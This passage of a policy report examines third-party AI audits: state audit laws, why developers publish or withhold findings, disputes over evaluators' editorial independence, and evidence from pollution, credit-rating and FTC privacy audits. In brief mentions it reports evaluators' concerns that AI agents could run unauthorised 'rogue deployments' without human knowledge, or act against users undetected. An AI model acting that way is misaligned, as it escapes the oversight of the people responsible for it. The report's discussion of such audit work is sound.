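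Companies may still choose to have an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the company had one, though it doesn't settle the case. Companies therefore have a reason to hire an auditor, and courts have a reason to ask what the audit covered.

The second law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors can't negotiate a job with a company they are auditing, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. If the law defines a covered audit as SB 813 does, outside testers such as the broadcasters who examined AI answers about the news would not need to register, because they don't examine internal controls.

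California's criteria for auditors are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and its register of auditors may open a year later. Developers covered by the Illinois law will therefore probably choose their first auditors before they can use either.

Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to investigate licensing for independent AI auditors, and a bill could follow in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists HB 797 with a companion bill, SB 384.

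| Law | Date | Who must have an audit | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | In effect since July 2023 | Employers that use covered hiring tools | Selection rates by sex and race |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Binding on the first services since August 2023 | Designated platforms and search engines | Compliance, including how the service assesses risks to users |
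| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework |
| California SB 813 | Criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | Nobody | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| California AB 1405 | Register due by 1 January 2029 | Nobody | Sets rules for auditors |
| Virginia HB 797 | Bill possible in early 2027 | Nobody | Undecided |

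None of these laws requires an auditor to measure a system's effect on people, and they require little information about its use. New York's audits usually give the number of applicants a tool assessed, but they often pool data from several employers, so readers can't tell how many of those applicants applied to a particular one.

### Why audit procedures at all?

One reason is that the worst outcomes are too rare to measure. If a developer has operated for ten years without causing a catastrophe, the same calculation as for a clean set of tests puts the upper limit on its risk at 26% a year, with 95% confidence. Getting better outcome data would mean waiting for disasters, so a regulator can learn more by checking whether the developer tested its models, limited access to them and responded to warnings.

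Procedural audits also give clearer answers. Two competent auditors should agree on whether a company ran a test it had promised to run, but they may well disagree about whether the test measured anything important. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. If the law required auditors to judge whether a system is safe, developers could dispute every unfavourable result.

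The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators in Illinois and California, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on a company's accounts. It points out that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose fraud came to light in 2001. A failed audit can ruin an auditor, but that threat did not prevent Arthur Andersen's failure. The comparison is also weak because companies prepare their accounts under common rules, so investors can compare their profits, whereas each developer in Illinois writes its own framework.

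Procedural audits can make effects easier to measure later. Chicago's inspector general had to reconstruct event numbers that police officers had shortened, and New York's researchers often couldn't tell when an employer had started using a tool. If an auditor made sure that a company recorded its software versions, release dates and failures, the next auditor could compare those records with what happened to users. This benefit depends on the law requiring the right records. The Illinois law concentrates on catastrophic risk, so its audits may produce little information about everyday harm.

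Legislators could also require a few measures of behaviour. A law might make developers publish the share of crisis conversations that led to a referral, a figure missing from the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens, and make auditors check it. Parents would learn more from that than from a statement that the company followed its plan. Two California bills on companion chatbots and children's safety, AB 2023 and SB 1119, move in this direction. Each had passed one house of the legislature by August 2026, and Steptoe lists independent audits of the chatbots among their requirements. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that AI audits will be prominent in 2027.

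## Why developers publish audit findings or withhold them

The EU and Illinois laws give companies a deadline for publishing audit reports. In most other cases, a developer that hires an auditor or grants inside access can negotiate what the public will learn. Developers often have a reason to withhold results, although some economic theory suggests they should gain little by it, because customers will assume the worst of a company that hides its results. That theory depends on several assumptions, and developers have a reason to stay silent when one of them fails.

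### Why silence should give away a bad result

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose three developers have chatbots that scored 90, 60 and 30 out of 100 in safety audits. Buyers know that all three have a score but see only the published ones. They value each developer that withholds its score at the average of the withheld scores.

1. If nobody publishes, buyers value each developer at 60. The developer with 90 therefore gains by publishing.
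2. Buyers now value the other two at 45, the average of 60 and 30, so the developer with 60 publishes as well.
3. Only one silent developer is left, and buyers can work out that it scored 30.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI audits, no law would have to require publication. But it works only if buyers know that an audit took place and notice when the result is missing. The published scores must also be true, and publishing them must cost nothing.

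### When buyers can't tell whether an audit exists

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed what happens if some companies have nothing to publish. Suppose there are 600 developers and half have never had an audit. Of the other 300, 100 scored 90, 100 scored 60 and 100 scored 30. The developers without audits would also average 60, but they can't prove it.

Buyers can't distinguish these 300 developers from the 100 that are hiding a score of 30:

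**value of a silent developer = (300 × 60 + 100 × 30) / 400 = 52.5**

A developer with an audit score of 60 still publishes it, because buyers value a developer that publishes nothing at 52.5. A developer with a score of 30 withholds it, and buyers overvalue that developer by 22.5 points. This hurts developers that have no audit, because buyers value them 7.5 points below their true average.

Silence becomes safer as audits become rarer:

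| Share of developers without an audit | Buyers' value of a silent developer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30 |
| 10% | 37.5 |
| 50% | 52.5 |
| 90% | 58.9 |

When no audit is published, buyers of AI systems often don't know why. In New York, for example, researchers couldn't tell whether an employer had hidden a bias audit or hadn't needed one.

METR acknowledges that its pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let companies leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company before that approval, so a company could have read its report and then withdrawn. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies. A stricter rule might have made the list of participants shorter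 but more informative.

A developer can also avoid a bad result by refusing the test. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The refusal became public, so buyers knew that the institute had no result for that model. But they couldn't infer what the test would have found, since a company may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

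### What publishing can cost

Unravelling can also stop early if publishing is expensive. Suppose all three developers in the first example have audits, but publishing costs each of them the equivalent of 25 points. The developer with 90 still publishes, because the remaining 65 is better than the 60 it would get if all three stayed silent. Buyers then value the other two at 45. The developer with 60 would have only 35 left after publishing, so it stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from the developer with 30. It would publish only if buyers assumed that every silent developer had scored 30. So when publishing is expensive, a developer that stays silent may have a mediocre result rather than a terrible one.

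One reason developers withhold findings is to protect trade secrets. An auditor who explains why a safeguard fails may have to describe how it works, which could help competitors or people who want to get around the safeguard.

Developers may also withhold findings because of legal liability. In a hypothetical case, a developer learns that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. It expects to pay $10 million in lawsuits if it publishes the finding. If it hides the finding, it pays $40 million in court awards if someone discovers it and nothing otherwise. With a 15% chance of discovery, it would expect to pay $6 million on average, so hiding the finding is cheaper. Publishing is cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeds 25%.

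A developer may also decide not to have its system audited at all. Courts can treat a company more harshly if it knew about a danger and did nothing, so an audit that finds a fault may increase the company's liability even if nobody publishes the report. The risk is greatest for a company that doesn't intend to fix what the auditor finds.

### Negotiations over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the discussions who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

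According to these people, the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. One proposal would bar an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. Another would have employees observe the evaluators at work, but this might make staff less willing to speak openly to them.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, though by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said the account didn't fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and publication, while it reviews and approves reports by new firms until they have learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to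 approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

Anthropic's reply is more generous than some of its written terms. METR had worked with the company before, yet Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review. Even an unused veto can influence how an auditor words a finding, and readers can't observe that influence.

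Some contracts restrict publication less. Reuters saw one that, by Stan's account, lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, and some laboratories already use it. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that evaluators of OpenAI's GPT-5 could publish without approval after the model's release if they ran their tests independently on the deployed version. Developers give up less by allowing this after release than before, because outsiders can test a released product anyway.

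The terms of four arrangements differ in what the company can remove and what the auditor can say about it:

| Arrangement | Company's power over the report | What the auditor can say about missing material |
|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot | No approval of the public report, but companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information | METR could note redactions, but did so only when it judged them highly relevant |
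| METR's November work on Anthropic | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| New evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic reviews and signs off the report | Not reported |

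These terms generally protect an auditor's conclusions better than its evidence. According to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the November work had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have interpreted it differently. METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Cotra argues that the evidence should be public because the field can't develop safety standards if it relies on opaque judgements. This objection to withholding evidence is serious for questions about loss of control, which have no settled methods. It is weaker if an auditor has only counted something. For example, if an auditor reports that 74 of 100 parental alerts arrived on time, readers need to know how the auditor defined "on time" and sampled the alerts, but they don't need the messages themselves.

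Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee told an auditor working under this rule that nobody checks safety alerts at night. If the company refused to confirm this and no log recorded when staff opened the alerts, the auditor couldn't publish it. Apollo can still tell readers when OpenAI has declined to attest to something, and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

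In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Restricting access can keep a finding from the public as effectively as redaction, because the auditor never obtains the evidence.

### Research that companies stopped or discouraged

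In a project that began in 2020, Meta worked with the research firm Nielsen to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Plaintiffs suing Meta and other social media companies said in court filings, which became public in November 2025, that these people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta ended the work without publishing the results. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

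That criticism could be right, because participants' expectations can bias their answers, as in the trial that paid people to give up AI. But Meta could have foreseen this weakness before it saw any results, and it could have published the study and described the flaw. The plaintiffs chose which documents to quote, so the filings may not give a complete account of Meta's reasons.

For its 2020 election studies, by contrast, Meta agreed in advance that it couldn't restrict the findings, and the papers were published. The projects covered different subjects, so the comparison doesn't prove that the agreement made the difference, but the agreement did prevent Meta from stopping publication after seeing an unwelcome result.

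The evidence about OpenAI's economic research is less specific. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that members of the economic research team had left and that people close to the company thought it had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, was among those who left. He had told colleagues that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and expanded the scope of its research.

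Both sides could be right, since a company can publish more research while avoiding certain subjects. The reports described a general reluctance but didn't identify a completed study that outsiders could ask OpenAI to release. They are therefore weaker evidence of suppression than the Meta filings, though they raise the possibility that researchers drop some questions before there are any results to withhold.

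### Unwelcome findings that developers allowed

Developers have published results that make them look bad. OpenAI released its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and it published a trial with MIT that linked heavier ChatGPT use to greater loneliness. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and released the results, which showed flaws in both companies' products, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

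Anthropic has also allowed METR to contradict it, including on the early warning threshold in METR's November review. In its May review, METR criticised the staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

A developer can have good reasons to publish unfavourable findings and accept the criticism. Readers have little reason to believe a company's results if it publishes only favourable ones, and a company that expects a fault to become public may prefer to explain it first. It can also announce a remedy with the findings, as OpenAI did when it published estimates of distress among its users.

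These examples can't show how often developers publish bad news. If a developer has published six unwelcome findings, it may have hidden none or 60, which would put its publication rate at 100% or 9%. To calculate the rate, an outsider would need a list of every audit the developer has started.

Auditors may also choose to withhold findings. In its four-company pilot, METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out such claims is normal editing, but avoiding comparisons removes information that buyers could use. METR still published the unwelcome conclusion that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

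### What developers disclose about use and impact

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell in the December 2025 edition. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, their training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release.

The researchers had added and changed indicators, so part of the fall in scores may reflect harder questions. The index also measures disclosure, not performance, so a developer that published a detailed account of serious harm could score higher than one that caused no harm and published nothing.

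A developer with a low index score for impact isn't necessarily hiding results, because many developers may never have measured how their products affect users. An index could separate the two cases by asking each developer whether it has run such a study, even if the results remain private. Buyers would then know which companies have unpublished results.

### What happens after publication

A 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru provides some of the best-known evidence that naming companies changes their behaviour. They found that software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that judged people's sex from photographs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

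In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested these products and added two that the first audit hadn't named, from Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in 2018 had released new versions that made fewer errors, with the largest improvements for darker-skinned women. Amazon's and Kairos's products made more errors on this group than any of the three updated products.

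The comparison suggests that publicity helped, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos. Suppose a named product's error rate fell from 30% to 10%, while an unnamed product's ended at 25%. If the unnamed product had started at 25%, naming might explain the whole difference in improvement. If it had started at 45%, both would have improved by 20 points, and naming might have made no difference.

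Later cases fit the same pattern. Epic released a better sepsis model after researchers criticised the first one, and AI assistants made fewer significant errors in the BBC's second round of tests. But both might have improved anyway as the technology advanced. Many healthcare organisations also kept using the old sepsis model, so a developer's response may not reach every user.

An auditor could test the effect of publicity. It might examine 40 hiring programs, send every company its results, and publicly name a random 20. After six months it would test all 40 again. With so few programs, the auditor could reliably detect only a difference between the groups of about 0.9 standard deviations, or about 0.5 if scores in the two rounds correlated at 0.8. It would have to exclude from the experiment any faults so dangerous that users should know immediately.

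Publicity can also lead a developer to improve its score without helping users. Suppose 1,000 people describe a medical emergency to a chatbot, which wrongly reassures 50 and advises the other 950 correctly. After a critical audit, the developer changes the chatbot so that it refuses to answer 600 of them, wrongly reassures 20 and advises 380 correctly. The failure rate falls from 5% to 2%, but 570 fewer people receive correct advice. An auditor should therefore publish the numbers of correct answers and refusals alongside the failures.

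### Registering audits in advance

If an auditor or developer had to register each audit before it started, buyers would know which companies had results to publish. In Dye's example, buyers could then tell the 100 developers hiding a score of 30 from the 300 without an audit. A useful registration would name the system, its version, the auditor, the questions and the planned publication date.

Registration also makes it harder for developers to publish only the best of several results. Suppose a chatbot's true score is 60, but each audit has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that commissions five audits and publishes only the highest score will report about 72 on average. A register would list the other four audits.

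Two evaluators have done something similar voluntarily. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what Transluce plans to assess during six weeks at OpenAI, what it expects to publish and the conditions for its staff. Apollo Research announced the four areas of its pilot before reporting results. If either evaluator omits a subject from its final report, readers can ask why.

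Apollo Research also recommends that evaluators test specific safety claims by developers and report the results publicly. Fixing the claims in advance would make omissions easier to spot, but the developer could still choose claims that are easy to satisfy. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, proposing conditions for outside evaluators embedded in the companies.

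A voluntary register would let a developer run a private test first and register an audit only if it expects to pass. A law could require developers to register every outside audit above a certain size. Internal research, such as Meta's deactivation study, would be harder to cover because companies test their products constantly and regulators would have to decide which tests count.

### Fixed dates and disputed redactions

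Without a fixed publication date, a company can delay an audit report until the system it describes is no longer in use. If a chatbot's developer replaces the model every six months, a report published after seven months can't help anyone decide whether to use the tested version. An auditor could set the publication date before starting and give the developer a short period to correct errors. In its pilot, METR sent companies a draft one week before its planned publication date, to notify them rather than to ask for their approval.

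Some findings need a longer delay before publication. If an auditor discovers how to make a chatbot reveal users' private messages, publishing the method immediately could help attackers. The auditor could report on the planned date that the fault exists and how serious it is, then release the technical details after a second deadline, by which time the developer should have fixed the fault.

Redactions need a different rule, because the developer knows what is secret but also benefits from removing criticism. The developer could request each redaction and give a reason, and someone who works for neither the developer nor the auditor could decide. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) partly followed this arrangement. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the report, and METR's published review summarized the redactions planned for the public version. METR could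 comment on the cuts, but it was also the auditor. When six METR staff later began working inside Anthropic, the company kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes reports.

An independent decision-maker could often publish a less precise version of a secret instead of withholding it. Brinsa reports METR's view that, for Anthropic's research speed-up, "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The rounded figure would have revealed little more to competitors, but it would have corrected a misleading impression.

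The decision-maker would need technical knowledge and secure facilities, and companies would have to trust it with their secrets. It could also redact too much, because it would be blamed immediately for a leak, while an unnecessary redaction might go unnoticed. If it published how many requests it accepts and rejects, with a general reason for each, outsiders could look for that bias.

### Limited legal protection

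Legislators could also reduce the cost of publishing. In the earlier example, the developer expected to pay $10 million if it published a dangerous fault and $6 million on average if it hid the fault. If a law cut the $10 million to $5 million for companies that published promptly and fixed the fault, publishing would be cheaper than hiding. Legislators could get the same result without reducing anyone's compensation by raising the chance of discovery above 25%, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

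The protection would have to be narrow. A law might bar plaintiffs from using the audit report to seek extra punitive damages but still let them seek compensation and prove the fault from logs or other evidence. If it also protected the underlying facts, a company could keep damaging records out of court by putting them in an audit. A developer should lose the protection if it hid the report, missed the publication date or left the fault in place.

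## How choosing and paying the auditor changes the findings

Publication rules help little if an auditor has already softened its findings to keep a client. Under the Digital Services Act, the Illinois law and many voluntary arrangements, the developer chooses the auditor and can look for a lenient one. Researchers have tested a similar arrangement in pollution audits in India, where they could compare the auditors' readings with independent measurements.

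### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, which should visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate.

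*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking and analysing all the readings at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking them.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the usual one. The reform had four parts:

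- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, whatever they found.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. If an auditor invented ten readings, there was an 89% chance that the colleges would check at least one of them.
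- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the usual system. The table shows the share of readings across all pollutants that were within the legal limit. The figures for the reformed system are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

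| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-checks within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about four fifths. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report figures just below the limit. For particles in chimney gases, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks, and 59% of the back-checks were over the limit. If plants had been keeping their emissions just within the limit, the back-checks would also have clustered just below it.

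About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit report, which could have biased the comparison. But Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data for the plants' characteristics and got similar results on false compliance.

### What the plants did about pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the estimated difference larger. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

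The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution. These plants risked the most severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its actions were closure warnings or orders to disconnect utilities, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit.

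Accurate audits therefore reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest bias audit in New York might have less effect, because Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using a tool regardless of its impact ratio.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment measured the combined effect of assigning auditors, paying them centrally, paying them more and checking their work, so it can't show how much each part contributed to the improvement. Testing each part alone against the usual system would have required five groups of about 95 plants each, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small for that.

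Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when the researchers had assigned the firm to the plant. The reform therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest firms, or by giving firms more money to spend on all their audits. When the researchers compared the same firms' readings with back-checks, the estimated effect was in the same direction but less precise and not statistically significant.

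Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This is some evidence that the new pay rule affected their reports, but the rule applied to every auditor in the group at the same time, so another change that year could also explain the jump.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business even with back-checks. The experiment therefore gives little support to a proposal that copies only one part, such as a central fund for AI audits with nobody checking the auditors' work.

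### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's already charged issuers, so researchers could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch.

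Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more need of a favourable rating.

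A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, sets out the argument that a contract between agency and issuer should improve the flow of private information. If issuers began to share good news that S&P had missed, its ratings could have risen and become more accurate. To tell this apart from leniency, researchers have to compare ratings with later defaults, as in outcome validation.

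The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends having issuers pay for ratings, pointing out that mortgage securities with better ratings defaulted less often even during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. But ratings can be in the right order and still all be too generous. Suppose an agency's top-rated bonds are expected to default 1% of the time and its middle-rated bonds 5%, but the actual rates are 10% and 30%. The ranking is correct, but investors who trusted the top rating took ten times the risk they expected. An AI audit can fail in the same way if it ranks products correctly but passes all of them as safe.

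### The privacy assessments of Facebook

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had misled users about privacy. The order, which became final in 2012, required an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011) specified a "qualified, objective, independent third-party professional", but Facebook itself was to obtain the assessment, and it hired the accounting firm PwC.

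The FTC (2012) called these assessments "privacy audits", which overstated what they involved. According to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, an auditor measures compliance against predefined criteria, whereas in these assessments the company sets the standard. Gray's *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) shows that Facebook's management wrote the criteria for its own assessment. Gray found no sign in the public version that the assessor had traced where users' data went, but she had only redacted documents to work from. She had worked at the FTC and then for DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google.

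PwC's 2017 assessment stated that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". PwC wrote this after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users, as the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2018) points out. It is unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the harvesting. An assessor that mainly tests management's statements can miss such a problem without being dishonest.

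Google had a similar order and the same assessor. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that PwC gave Google a clean report in 2012, and that the FTC learned from a newspaper, not from the assessment, that Google had bypassed privacy settings in Apple's browser.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order, and the two sides agreed on stricter terms. *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) explains that under these terms the assessor must rely mainly on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing. According to the FTC's summary, only the agency and an independent committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove the assessor.

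Facebook still selected the new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, but the FTC and the Justice Department had to approve it. In its first report, in July 2021, Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses" and concluded that substantial work remained, according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. When the FTC proposed further restrictions in 2023, the company, by then called Meta, replied that it had spent vast resources on an "industry-leading privacy program" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2023).

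The contrast between the 2017 and 2021 reports suggests that a company can choose its assessor and still receive criticism, provided it can't set an easy standard or dismiss the assessor on its own. But the Cambridge Analytica scandal had also put everyone involved under scrutiny. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes a critical report in 2019 by PwC, which had approved the controls two years earlier. The new rules therefore can't fully explain the change in tone.

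### How far this carries over to AI

Dishonest auditors were unusually easy to catch in Gujarat. The law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, a college could repeat a reading within days using the same method, and the state had enough qualified firms to assign them at random. But there is no agreed measure of AI's effects. Repeating a trial of whether a chatbot makes people lonely would be expensive, and the chatbot would probably have changed by the time a second team finished.

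Qualified people are also harder to find for AI audits. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and the colleges that checked their work never competed with them for business. Few organisations can examine a leading AI developer from the inside, so the back-checker might be the auditor's rival or hope to work for the same developer. Random assignment could also waste time, since each new auditor would have to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than one year where this learning takes a long time, as in financial auditing.

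A lenient AI auditor also has less need to invent results, because it can ask easier questions, choose a shorter follow-up period or accept the developer's definition of harm. A back-check that repeats the same measurement would confirm the result and miss the bias. In the hypothetical hospital case, repeating the auditors' checks on alert times would not show what nurses did next. Someone other than the developer therefore has to set or review the questions as well.

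These objections are weaker for much of the evidence about use and behaviour. Suppose an auditor labels 2,000 chatbot conversations by topic, and a second team labels a random 200 of them without seeing the auditor's answers. If careful people disagree on about 20% of such conversations, the two teams should differ on about 40. If both teams are honest and similarly skilled, the auditor's label should be the one more favourable to the developer in about half of those 40. If it were more favourable in 32, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

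Back-checkers can also repeat a scripted test. Suppose an auditor reports that a chatbot failed on 10 of 500 prompts, and a back-checker resubmits a random 100 of them and finds eight failures. A chatbot's answers vary, but chance would produce a failure rate this high only about one time in 200. The back-checker must use the same version and settings, so the developer would have to keep them available. The back-checker should also regrade the chatbot replies that the auditor stored. If the grades differ, the auditor may have been lenient, but if they match, the chatbot probably behaved differently in the two tests.

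Paying AI auditors for accuracy would need more care than it did in Gujarat. When OpenAI's researchers validated their classifiers, human labellers barely agreed on whether users were satisfied. An auditor paid for matching a back-checker's answers to such questions would have a reason to guess the conventional answer.

Back-checks can cover part of a study of effects. A second team could reanalyse the trial data, contact a sample of participants to confirm that they exist and took part, and compare the published outcomes with those registered in advance. These checks could reveal fabrication and selective reporting, but not whether a second trial would find the same effect.

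### Can reputation, liability and accreditation do the job?

Defenders of the usual arrangement argue that an auditor has more to lose from one exposed failure than it can gain from one client. Duflo and colleagues take this argument seriously. In related work, they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices, even in Gujarat. They also expect reputation to be a stronger check on auditors in markets with a few large firms.

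Reputation and legal liability discourage an auditor from hiding a fault only if someone might discover the failure. The auditor faces the same calculation as a developer deciding whether to publish a fault. If reporting the fault would lose the auditor a $500,000 contract and being exposed for hiding it would cost $5 million, hiding it has the lower expected cost when the chance of discovery is below 10%. Back-checks that raised the chance to 20% would make reporting less costly than hiding, even if the same party still paid the auditor.

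Financial auditing supports this argument but also shows its limits. Companies still hire and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and investors rely on the results. But after Enron's collapse destroyed Arthur Andersen, US legislators did not trust reputation to prevent another failure. As Duflo and colleagues describe, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. The law also restricted the other services auditors can sell to their clients. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but legislators did not adopt the idea.

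Duflo and colleagues conclude from this history that reporting isn't reliably honest without oversight, even in a very concentrated market. Their evidence is a series of scandals and reforms, not a comparison of similar companies under different rules, so it can't show how much the 2002 law improved audits. It may also understate how much reputation helps, because accurate audits attract no attention.

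Concern for their reputation is probably a weaker check on auditors of AI's effects than on financial auditors. A bankruptcy eventually exposes false accounts, and investors can compare the auditor's opinion with the losses. If a chatbot makes a million people slightly lonelier, no comparable event will reveal that the auditor missed it.

Accreditation could help by setting a minimum level of competence and giving someone the power to discipline auditors. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends regular tests of competence, public registers, peer review and published disciplinary decisions. It also recommends requiring professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer suitable policies. An insurer that pays for an auditor's mistakes has a reason to charge careless auditors more, although it too must be able to identify them.

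The auditors who filed false reports in Gujarat had certificates and relevant degrees, so certification alone is not enough. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke accreditation. To use that power well, it would need to repeat some of the auditors' work, which requires access to confidential transcripts and logs. Partnership on AI suggests that professional associations write such access into their agreements with members. Auditors would then need a matching clause in their contracts with developers, who could otherwise refuse to let the auditor of auditors see their records.

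## Who could commission audits of deployed AI

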